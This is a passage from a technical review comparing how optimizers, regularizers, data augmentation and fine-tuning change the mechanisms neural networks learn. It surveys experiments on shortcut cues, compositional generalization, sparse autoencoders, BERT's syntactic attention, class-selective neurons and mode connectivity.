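Once both features are fully learned, with strengths of 3 and 1 for example, they determine 75% and 25% of the answers. The resulting curves look much like the measured ones. But the researchers had to assume different final strengths for SGD and Muon, whereas in the linear theory both methods end with the same function. So the theory explains the order of learning better than it explains the final preference. The researchers also list a weight decay of 0.1 for Muon and none for SGD, which could account for part of the difference.

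### Stronger shortcuts

SGD looks worse in other experiments, where the shortcut was the stronger cue. In their study of imbalanced data, Vasudeva and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits, giving each digit the same colour in 99% of its training images. Muon and two simpler optimizers, gradient descent with momentum and sign descent with momentum, all gave nearly perfect accuracy on digits in their usual colours. Muon did better than the other two on digits in the opposite colours, especially early in training. The researchers found that colour made up the strongest components of the images and digit shape lay in weaker ones, so colour here corresponds to the bright pixel.

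Adam can also reduce a network's dependence on a strong shortcut. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed a small coloured patch on MNIST images, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. They trained a two-layer network to the same loss with Adam and with SGD, then swapped the colours. Accuracy on the recoloured images was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD.

They also stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of digit and vehicle that the network handled worst, was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced examples raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%, so even the SGD network had learned a good deal about vehicles but made almost no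 use of it. When the digit agreed with the label 99% of the time, both networks scored close to zero on their worst group before retraining.

Results on four standard datasets were more mixed. The averages weight each group equally, so relying on shortcuts affects them more than it affects ordinary test accuracy.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
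|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 71.9% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 67.6% | 68.2% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 54.4% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of social groups | 43.7% | 69.6% | 73.0% | 83.7% |

The gaps on the two image datasets are smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD was also 11 points behind on average, which suggests that it had trained the network less well. MultiNLI provides the best evidence that the networks relied on different features, because the gap was 13 points in the worst group but less than 2 points on average. The comparison still favours Adam somewhat, since the researchers tried two learning rates for Adam on each dataset and only one for SGD.

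In an artificial problem from the same paper, a change of this kind barely affected ordinary accuracy. The task was to separate two classes of points in a plane, and the best boundary was bent. Gradient descent produced an almost straight boundary that used only one of the two coordinates, while Adam produced a bent one that used both. At a comparable training loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

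Adam and Muon are not generally safer than SGD against shortcuts. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam, like Muon, could do worse than SGD when the pixel was dim. An engineer needs to know how strong the shortcut is compared with the cue the network should use to predict which optimizer will help.

### Combinations missing from training

A network can also be given new combinations of parts that were in its training data. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a routing task, which greatly simplifies the work of a model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. The task has seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network must turn each number into a fixed vector. Each domain has its own input or output layer, and all domains share one hidden layer.

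Training covered 14 of the 49 pairs of domains. Input domain 1 appeared with output domains 1 and 2, input domain 2 with output domains 2 and 3, and so on, up to input domain 7 with output domains 7 and 1. Here the researchers used spectral gradient descent as a stand-in for Muon.

Both networks fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right vectors for the other 35 pairs, but the network trained with spectral gradient descent did not. An ordinary test set would not have shown this difference, because four numbers and 14 pairs give only 56 possible questions from the training source, and both networks had learned all of them.

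The hidden layers also differed. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about four, so it passed on information in only four independent directions, just enough to distinguish four numbers. Input domains 1 and 2 must both produce the right vectors through output domain 2, so with no directions to spare they have to share an internal code. The same applies to domains 2 and 3, and so on around the circle, until all seven share one code that works with every output layer. Spectral gradient descent produced a hidden layer with a much higher effective rank, which left room to store the pairs separately.

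Dragutinović and colleagues explain the difference by counting pathways. A part of the hidden layer that serves many pairs of domains receives a larger gradient than a part that serves only one, so under SGD the shared part grows faster and dominates. Spectral gradient descent makes all directions of the update equally large, which removes this advantage.

They found a similar failure with full Muon in a small transformer. The network learned sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in fixed-size steps. For example, steps of 2 starting from 3 give 3, 5, 7, 1, 3 and so on. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The researchers then tested steps of −2, which a network could work out if it had learned how forward and backward steps are related.

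The SGD network predicted the new sequences nearly as well as it predicted sequences with steps of 2, but the Muon network predicted the new ones poorly. The SGD network relied more on one of the two attention heads in a layer, while the Muon network used both more evenly. Again, ordinary held-out data would not have revealed this difference, because five step sizes and eight starting points give only 40 different sequences.

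SGD's advantage is fragile, however. It disappeared when the researchers switched from squared error to −log p loss, added feed-forward layers, added layer normalization (which rescales activations), or reduced the rank of the attention heads. Language models normally use −log p loss, feed-forward layers and layer normalization. Stronger weight decay did not help Muon, and neither did introducing the step sizes gradually.

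Networks trained with Adam and AdamW also failed to generalize to steps of −2. The experiment is therefore evidence that a network can lose something when engineers replace SGD with a faster optimizer, but not that it loses more when they replace AdamW with Muon, as language model labs have done.

### Corrupted inputs and new tasks

A larger comparison favours Muon. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-S, on ImageNet photographs, and GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on web text. They gave every optimizer the same training budget and tuned each one's learning rate separately. They left SGD out of the language experiments because it trains language models poorly.

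To test robustness, they used photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and text with typing errors. To test transfer, they froze the image networks and trained a new final layer on other tasks, and they fine-tuned the language models on collections of instructions. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

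| Test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, damaged photographs (accuracy) | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, damaged photographs (accuracy) | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-18, recognizing car models (accuracy) | 49.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, recognizing car models (accuracy) | 44.8% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| Smaller GPT-2, text with typing errors (perplexity) | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| Smaller GPT-2, fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions (perplexity) | 16.3 | – | 15.1 |

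Muon had the best average in all eight combinations of image network and new task, but some of its leads were small. On ResNet-18, it led SGD by 0.3 points overall, and SGD was slightly better on blurred photographs. After fine-tuning, the GPT-2 models' results varied enough between seeds to overlap.

The researchers gave the networks the same training budget but did not match their accuracy on undamaged photographs. They also don't report that accuracy, so some of Muon's lead on damaged photographs could come from networks that were better on all photographs. The results are good evidence that Muon produced more useful networks for the same training budget, but weaker evidence that two networks equally accurate on undamaged photographs would differ on damaged ones.

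Their theoretical analysis does compare optimizers at the same loss. It uses a linear classifier, with spectral gradient descent in place of Muon and sign descent in place of Adam. The classes form groups, as beagles and retrievers both belong to the dogs. Each input has a part of strength a that its group shares and a part of strength b that identifies its class. Ruan and colleagues calculate how much more strongly the classifier separates groups than it separates classes within a group. With n classes in each group, this ratio is

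√(1 + a²n/b²) for simplified Muon and 1 + an/b for simplified Adam.

For eight classes per group and a = b, the ratios are 3 and 9. The simplified Adam classifier therefore depends much more on the difference between groups than the simplified Muon classifier does. At the same training loss, it also has a smaller average gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. In this model, two classifiers can therefore have the same loss but a different balance of features, as premises 2 and 3 require.

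### Rich features or memorization

These results are compatible with the experiments with pixels and missing combinations, because using more cues or directions helps in some tasks and hurts in others. Random damage to a photograph may destroy one cue and leave another intact, so a network that uses many cues has an advantage. The planted pixel is an extra cue that a network should ignore. In the routing task, the network must treat seven codes as versions of one thing, and spare directions make it easier to keep the codes separate. Ruan and colleagues did not plant any shortcuts, and Dragutinović and colleagues did not test random damage.

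The two groups do interpret effective rank in opposite ways. This is a measure of how many directions a matrix really uses. If qᵢ is the share of the total squared singular values that belongs to direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

The effective rank is four when four directions have equal shares, and close to one when a single direction has nearly everything. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, the effective rank of the activations was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. For the smaller GPT-2, it was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. Ruan and colleagues see a high effective rank as a sign of rich features. Dragutinović and colleagues, who looked at the hidden layer's weights in the routing task, see it as a sign of memorization.

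Either reading can be right, depending on how many directions the task needs. The routing task needs only four. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and a network that concentrates its activations in about two directions may be discarding information that another task could use. An auditor could not tell from a high effective rank alone whether an unfamiliar network had memorized its training data.

### Choosing an optimizer for the solution it finds

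Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and should also design them to produce solutions with particular properties. A network's architecture determines which functions it can represent, and the optimizer helps determine which of those functions training can reach.

Their first example is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. They trained a small network on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels rearranged differently. Shampoo, an optimizer that works on whole matrices as Muon does, gave higher average accuracy at the end than SGD or AdamW. The researchers tuned each optimizer separately and used the same starting weights for all three. In another test, a network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam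 it ended accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

The Shampoo network's activations had a lower effective rank than the other two networks' activations, which Pascanu and colleagues take as a sign that it wasted less capacity. Without its running averages, Shampoo reduces to spectral gradient descent, the simplified version of Muon. Yet Ruan and colleagues found that Muon raised the effective rank of activations. This makes it hard to generalize about matrix-based optimizers. Effective rank evidently depends too much on the data, the network and the details of the optimizer to be a reliable sign of which optimizer was used.

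Their other example deliberately gives up speed. An existing method called Power-propagation encourages sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero and engineers can remove them. It does this by rewriting each weight as a power of another number. Pascanu and colleagues propose changing the optimizer instead, so that small weights move slowly:

w ← w − η |w|^β g.

With β = 1 and equal gradients, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1, so small weights tend to stay small unless reducing the loss requires them.

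Engineers could get the effect in this example by changing the architecture instead, as Power-propagation does. Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that some properties may be easier to build into an optimizer. Also, people who fine-tune a large existing model usually can't change its architecture, but they can choose how to train it.

A more serious objection is that nobody knows which properties to ask for, and that networks should discover them from data. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every training method already has biases, so engineers might as well understand and use them. That is a good reason to study the biases, but it doesn't make choosing among them easier. In the pixel experiment, the better optimizer depended on the pixel's brightness, and an engineer who didn't know about the pixel would have had no reason to prefer either one.

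## Weight decay, other regularizers and data augmentation

Regularizers and data augmentation both penalize some solutions, so they might influence which mechanism a network learns at least as much as the optimizer does. But premise 2 is only about changes of mechanism, and many experiments don't separate these from two other effects. An intervention can also let a network generalize when it otherwise wouldn't, or just make it generalize sooner.

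### Weight decay in arithmetic networks

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained transformers with 0.82 million to 85 million parameters on modular arithmetic. Whether they memorized, generalized or collapsed depended on the strength of weight decay. Truong and colleagues found that, among networks that do generalize, stronger decay mainly makes them generalize sooner. Neither result shows whether two networks that both generalize do so in different ways.

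Kim, in *Representation Geometry Mediates Neural Circuit Formation*, comes closer by holding the timing nearly constant. Kim compared five regularization methods, with 20 seeds each. After tuning, every run grokked, typically around epoch 100, but the weight matrices were very different. Their condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, was about 1.35 with the best method, 72 with baseline training and more than 335 with the worst.

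These methods showed no difference in speed or success rate. They produced matrices with different condition numbers, but the condition number only describes how evenly a matrix stretches its inputs, and a network could carry out the same trigonometric algorithm whether that number is high or low. Kim also attributes 5 to 25% of the effect on grokking to the condition number, but this result is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.065).

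### Weight decay and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and to reconstruct the activations from those features. Because only a few features are active at a time, researchers hope that each one will match a recognizable property of the input, such as a red border. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from one layer of a vision transformer, recorded for randomly chosen image patches.

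*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests how the training recipe affects autoencoders. The researchers trained 64 small vision transformers on traffic signs with varied settings and found that weight decay was the main factor in how the autoencoders behaved. Their behavior changed sharply at a weight decay near 0.01, the default for AdamW in the software library PyTorch. The autoencoders kept reusing the same small set of features below that threshold and used a diverse set above it.

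The researchers also replaced the activations in deep layers with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of its performance the network kept. It kept more when the autoencoder had fewer dead features (ones that never activate) and when each feature responded to a single concept.

An interpretability researcher could therefore get a rich description of one network and a poor description of another because the two were trained with different weight decay. That matters to anyone who relies on autoencoders, but it is weaker evidence that the networks work differently. They might recognize signs by the same steps and differ only in how easily an autoencoder can separate their activations. The result also supports premise 3 only if the networks on either side of the threshold were equally accurate. The threshold of 0.01 probably won't carry over directly to other training recipes,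 because the effect of weight decay also depends on the learning rate.

*ViSAEBench* also suggests that the underlying network matters a great deal. Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 sparse autoencoders on activations from five pretrained vision transformers, and most of the variation in the autoencoders' quality came from the choice of transformer. Pretrained networks can differ in many ways besides weight decay, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of weight decay.

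The statistics of an autoencoder can also be hard to interpret. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza added a term to the loss that encourages related neurons to sit close together on an imaginary map. They tested how much of a vision transformer's behaviour a cluster of neighbouring neurons could reproduce. At one setting, the clusters were 2.79 times as effective as random groups of the same size, so the regularizer had concentrated the circuit. The share of dead features in the autoencoders rose 19-fold. In the traffic sign experiment, dead features indicated that the tool was working badly, but here they accompanied a circuit that was easier to locate. The regularizer did not change the scores for how specialized single neurons were.

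### Suppressing attention to syntax

Penalizing a mechanism itself is a more direct way to test whether a regularizer can select it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. During ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This structure appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

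Chen and colleagues controlled the structure by adding a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ × (sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs of words).

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words of a pair. A positive λ suppresses attention to syntax and a negative λ promotes it. Each version was trained with three seeds. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the grammatical sentence.

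| Attention to syntax | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, the model learned a different strategy. Its loss began to fall steeply at about 6,000 steps, much earlier than usual, and the model improved first at predictions that used long stretches of context. Its attention also depended less on how close a word was. They conclude that the model relied more on the general meaning of the passage than on local grammar, though they warn that attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

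This is good evidence that a regularizer can change which strategy a language model learns. But the change was visible in the loss. The losses at 100,000 steps were 1.77 and 2.02, which correspond to typical probabilities of 17% and 13% for the hidden word.

The version with brief suppression, which covered just 1% of the run, is more relevant to premise 3. These models learned faster early on, but their small lead at 100,000 steps had disappeared by 300,000. Their word probabilities still differed from those of ordinary models by more than two ordinary models trained from different seeds differed from each other. Their internal representations, however, had become nearly as similar to those of ordinary models as the representations of two ordinary seeds were to each other. So the intervention had a lasting effect that neither the loss nor a standard measure of internal similarity would have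 revealed. That measure compares overall patterns of activation and does not identify circuits, so the cause of the difference remains unknown.

The models did worst when the researchers removed the penalty during the early transition, at about 6,000 steps. When they kept the penalty for longer, the sudden rise in attention to syntax never occurred, even after the penalty was gone.

Chen and colleagues showed the importance of syntactic attention by intervening during training. A comparison of seeds would have missed it: among 25 publicly released BERT models trained with different seeds, they found no correlation between the strength of syntactic attention and either the loss or the grammar score.

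Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, add a loss that encourages chosen circuits to represent sentences as trees. They hope this will help models learn from less data, so regularizers like this could also be used to speed up training. Engineers who used one for that purpose would be deliberately changing the mechanism the model learns.

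### Neurons that respond to one class

Image classifiers contain neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should study how training produces a model's behaviour, and not just the finished model, and they use these neurons as a warning. Selective neurons looked like a promising way to understand networks because each one is easy to label, but that doesn't show that the network needs them.

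Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured a neuron's selectivity as

SI = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its average activation for its favourite class and r is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They added the average selectivity to the loss with an adjustable weight, so they could raise or lower it during training, and ran 20 seeds for each setting.

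Cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. On a harder dataset, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy on every dataset.

They also checked whether the network had only moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. The best combinations they could find were less selective too, so the regularizer had done more than move selectivity out of single neurons.

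The CIFAR-10 result is strong evidence for premise 1 at the level of circuits. It shows that a regularizer can greatly change how many neurons a researcher could label by class while test accuracy stays the same. But engineers don't add this regularizer to save time, so the result is better evidence of what a training recipe can do than of what speed interventions usually do.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, explain why these neurons appear even though a trained network hardly needs them. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell in the early and middle layers. When they penalized selectivity in those layers from the start, accuracy was lower for as long as the penalty lasted. When they introduced the penalty after the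 first epoch or later, accuracy was almost normal.

Biderman and colleagues summarize this work by saying that selective neurons damaged performance and were a remnant of early training. The claim that they were a remnant is well supported for the early and middle layers, but the claim that they damaged performance is too strong. Reducing selectivity did not affect accuracy on CIFAR-10 until the reduction was extreme, and suppressing it in the first epoch on ImageNet was harmful. The last layers also stayed selective, and removing their selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones.

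### Plasticity rules and sparse parity

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) tested seven rules modelled on the brain, two of which accounted for most of the effect on grokking. The first, homeostasis, raises the threshold of a neuron that is active too often and lowers it for one that is active too rarely. The second, structural plasticity, keeps only the largest 35% of the incoming connections and updates the selection every ten epochs.

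Leon's first task was sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first three. The network has 1,000 hidden neurons and must discover that the other 37 numbers are irrelevant. These are averages over 20 runs:

| Rules in use | Epoch of perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| Homeostasis | 69 |
| Structural plasticity | 43 |
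| Both | 22 |
| All seven | 18 |

Here the networks could solve the task without the rules, but they generalized faster with them. The rules also affected the circuit. Leon ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and counted how many of the top ones were enough to reproduce all of the network's decisions. With both main rules, it took about seven. In the fifteen fastest combinations of rules, 71% of the hidden neurons on average were completely inactive, compared with almost none in the fifteen slowest.

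Faster training didn't consistently produce smaller circuits. The fastest combination reached perfect accuracy at epoch 17 and needed about seven neurons. Another combination, without structural plasticity, also needed about seven but took until epoch 66. A third took until epoch 36 and needed 24. Leon describes earlier work on this task, which found that ordinary training also replaces a large memorizing circuit with a small one when the network groks. Some of the rules may therefore only speed up a change that would have happened anyway.

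On Leon's second task, the rules made generalization possible. Each example is a list of 40,000 numbers that belongs to one of four clusters, two for each answer, and 5% of the training labels are wrong. Without any rules, the network fitted all 200 training examples by step 994, but its accuracy on new examples stayed close to chance through step 5,000. With all connections in place, only networks with homeostasis reached perfect test accuracy. When Leon limited the connections to 35%, some networks without homeostasis reached it too.

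In networks that already had homeostasis, limiting the connections led to reaching 90% accuracy sooner in all 17 comparisons, but 100% later in 16 of the 17. Whether structural plasticity speeds up training here therefore depends on the target accuracy.

Networks that solved this task also differed internally. Leon scored how strongly each neuron preferred one cluster, from 0 for no preference to 1 for responding to only one cluster. With all seven rules in use, the average score was 0.72 in networks with every connection in place and 0.43 in networks with 35% of them, although both designs could reach perfect test accuracy. This is better evidence for premise 2 than the faster training on parity, because networks with the same accuracy divided the work among their neurons differently. Leon didn't trace the steps of either network, so they may still share an algorithm.

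All these results come from training with SGD. In a few additional tests with Adam and similar optimizers, generalization was usually worse and sometimes came later, so the benefits may not carry over to the optimizers that engineers use for language models.

### Data augmentation

Augmentation teaches a network to ignore a change to the input. A network that fits both a photograph of a cat and its mirror image must give the same answer to both, which rules out mechanisms that depend on which way the cat faces. Dragutinović and colleagues planted a shortcut in images of handwritten digits by adding a bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. Shifting the images by large random amounts would have made this shortcut unreliable.

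But augmentation constrains only a network's output. To give the same output for a photograph and its mirror image, a network could compute features that are the same for both directions, or it could learn one detector for cats that face left and another for cats that face right, then combine them at the end. Both networks would pass any test with mirrored photographs.

The same limit applies to modular addition. Replacing the question (a, b) with (a + 1, b − 1) leaves the sum unchanged. For a modulus of 59, repeating this change turns one question into all 59 questions that share its answer. A training set with one question for each answer would therefore grow to cover all 3,481 possible questions. This augmentation would make it much easier to generalize but wouldn't by itself favour the Clock or the Pizza, since both algorithms answer every question correctly.

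Data augmentation can change whether an image classifier relies more on texture or shape. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When a standard ResNet-50 chose one of the two, it chose the shape only 22% of the time, whereas people did so about 96% of the time. The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A network trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. However, it was less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the two networks did not behave the same way on them.

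Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith showed in 2020 that more ordinary augmentations also change which cues networks rely on. Colour distortion, noise and blur made networks rely more on shape, while aggressive random cropping made them rely more on texture. Cropping often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface. Hermann and her colleagues could also recover information about shape from inside networks that relied more on texture. As with the digits and pixels, the networks represented both cues but differed in how much they used each.

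In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Tom Burgert and colleagues question the original diagnosis, arguing that it is misleading to test a network by forcing it to choose between conflicting cues. They instead removed shape, texture and colour information separately and measured how much performance fell each time. By this test, standard image classifiers depended mostly on local shape, and modern training methods reduced that dependence. Augmentation still changes results on the original test, but it is less clear that the change is from texture to shape.

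The timing of augmentation may matter as much as its type. Ranadive and colleagues cite a 2019 study of weight decay and augmentation by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, who found that removing some forms of regularization after the early phase of training, or adding them for the first time then, had little effect on performance. Describing only the settings at the end of a run could therefore leave out the ones that mattered most.

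No well-known study has compared the circuits of networks trained with and without augmentation at equal accuracy. The texture experiments show which cues affect the answer, but they don't trace how the network combines them. A good first experiment would be to train networks from several random seeds with and without mirrored photographs, match their accuracy on ordinary photographs, and check whether a photograph and its mirror image activate the same neurons in the early layers or separate groups whose signals combine only near the output.

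## What paths between trained networks reveal about their mechanisms

Tracing a circuit is slow, and few researchers have done it for two training recipes side by side. A faster way to compare two networks is to mix their weights and measure how well the mixtures perform. This needs only the weights and some data, so a researcher could apply it to any two recipes that produce networks of the same shape. The two networks might work in the same way if the mixtures perform as well as the originals, and might work differently if the mixtures fail. Either inference can be wrong, but both hold often enough to be useful.

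### Mode connectivity and the loss barrier

One can treat all of a network's weights as the coordinates of a single point θ. The straight line between networks A and B then consists of the mixtures

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_A + t θ_B,

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in A and B. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss L on a path rises above the level interpolated from its two ends:

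barrier = max over t of [L(θ(t)) − (1 − t) L(θ_A) − t L(θ_B)].

Suppose A has a loss of 3.50 and B has a loss of 3.40. The interpolated level halfway between them is then 3.45. If the halfway mixture has a loss of 3.65, and no other mixture exceeds its own interpolated level by more, the barrier is 0.20.

Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier along the straight line is close to zero. Mode connectivity is a weaker condition that requires only some path of low loss, which may bend. (A mode is a low-loss solution that training has found.) In 2018, two research groups found that such paths generally exist between image classifiers trained from different seeds. One way to build a path is with the curve

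θ(t) = (1 − t)² θ_A + 2t(1 − t) θ_M + t² θ_B,

where θ_M is a third set of weights. Researchers keep A and B fixed and train θ_M until the loss is low all along the curve.

### Matching the neurons first

Mixing pairs each neuron in A with the neuron in the same position in B, but the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. In the following example, network A has two ReLU neurons, and its correct output is its input x. Network B is network A with the two neurons swapped.

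| Network | Neuron 1 (incoming, outgoing weight) | Neuron 2 (incoming, outgoing weight) | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1 |
| B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Halfway | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, but B's neurons are in swapped order. Averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs 0. With squared error on x = 1, the loss barrier between A and B is 1. Swapping B's neurons back before averaging removes the barrier.

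A layer of just ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so researchers can't try them all. In activation matching, they run both networks on the same inputs. They then reorder B's neurons, one layer at a time, to match A's activations as closely as possible, though this can miss the best order.

As *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) recounts, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that all solutions found by SGD are linearly connected once their neurons are suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues confirmed this for some image classifiers, but only ones 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Other researchers later extended the result to more designs, including transformers. When Kiss and colleagues matched pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers at standard and double width, the barriers remained large. A barrier between two ordinary networks trained with different recipes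 is therefore weak evidence by itself that their mechanisms differ, since two networks trained with the same recipe from different seeds may have just as large a barrier between them.

### Networks that rely on a planted cue

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether low-loss paths can join networks that use different cues. They define an intervention as a change to one property of the input, such as the background of a photograph, that leaves the rest alone. A network is invariant to an intervention if randomizing that property does not raise its loss. They call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. By this definition, networks with identical outputs are always similar, even the evolved and trained networks that draw the same skull.

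The researchers added a 3 × 3 box to photographs from CIFAR-10's ten classes as a cue, with its position depending on the class. They used SGD to train some image classifiers on photographs with boxes and others on photographs without them. When the researchers moved the boxes to random positions, the classifiers trained with boxes became much less accurate, while those trained without boxes scored the same.

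Loss stayed low along curved paths between the two kinds of network, but not along straight lines, even after activation matching. The curves also worked only on the kind of data used to find them. A curve with low loss on photographs with the usual boxes could have high loss when the boxes were in random places, so the networks along it did not all use the same cue.

A curved path between two networks is poor evidence that their mechanisms are similar. Lubana and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem which implies that, for certain activation functions, a zero-loss path joins any two zero-loss solutions if each layer has one more neuron than the task requires. This holds even if the two networks use different cues.

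### Removing a shortcut by fine-tuning

Engineers often try to stop a network from relying on a shortcut by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a smaller set of examples that lack the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues found that this can fail without affecting the usual score. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on its shortcut, the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one learned to ignore the box.

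The one exception to this pattern was a network originally trained only on photographs with a box. It had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism, and a barrier appeared even with a small learning rate.

A large learning rate can remove the network's reliance on the boxes, but when clean examples are scarce it also destroys much of what the network has already learned. Connectivity-based fine-tuning is meant to avoid this by deliberately creating a barrier between the original network and the fine-tuned one. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss on clean examples. The first picks a random point on the straight line between the two networks and pushes the loss on photographs with boxes towards 1 at that point. The second makes the network's average internal representation of each class similar with and without the boxes.

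The table shows accuracy for a network originally trained on a set of photographs, 60% of which had boxes. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 2,500 photographs without boxes. For the last column, they replaced each photograph with one from a random class and counted the class indicated by the box as correct, so a network that ignores boxes should score about 10%.

| Method | No box | Usual box | Random box | Random photograph, usual box |
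|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

An engineer who tested only on photographs without boxes would choose ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 1.6 points higher than the connectivity-based method. This supports premise 3, because the network that still depends on the shortcut scores higher on the usual metric.

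Much of the method's effect came from the barrier term. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, removing it raised the score in the last column from 14.6% to 81.6%. But the barrier term alone was not always enough. When the researchers attached a picture of clothing to each photograph as the cue and removed the second term, one network scored 71.3% without the clothing and 20.1% with it. It had learned to avoid the class that the clothing indicated, which also creates a barrier. Even with the full method, on CIFAR-100 with boxes in 90% of the original photographs, the fine-tuned network still followed the box 46% of the time when the photograph was random.

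These experiments show that barriers often appear between networks that use different cues. They are less informative about premise 2, because Lubana and colleagues produced the different mechanisms mainly by changing the training data. The fine-tuning learning rate is the closest they come to a choice made for speed, since engineers do raise it to save time.

### Text classifiers in separate basins

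Barriers can also appear between networks trained on the same data. McCoy and colleagues had trained 100 copies of BERT that scored almost the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) mixed the weights of these networks. A matching algorithm did not reorder any neurons.

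The researchers measured each line by its convexity gap, the largest barrier between any two points on it. Suppose the loss along a line goes 0.50, 0.42, 0.48, 0.42, 0.50. The loss never rises above its level at the ends, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But it rises by 0.06 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.06.

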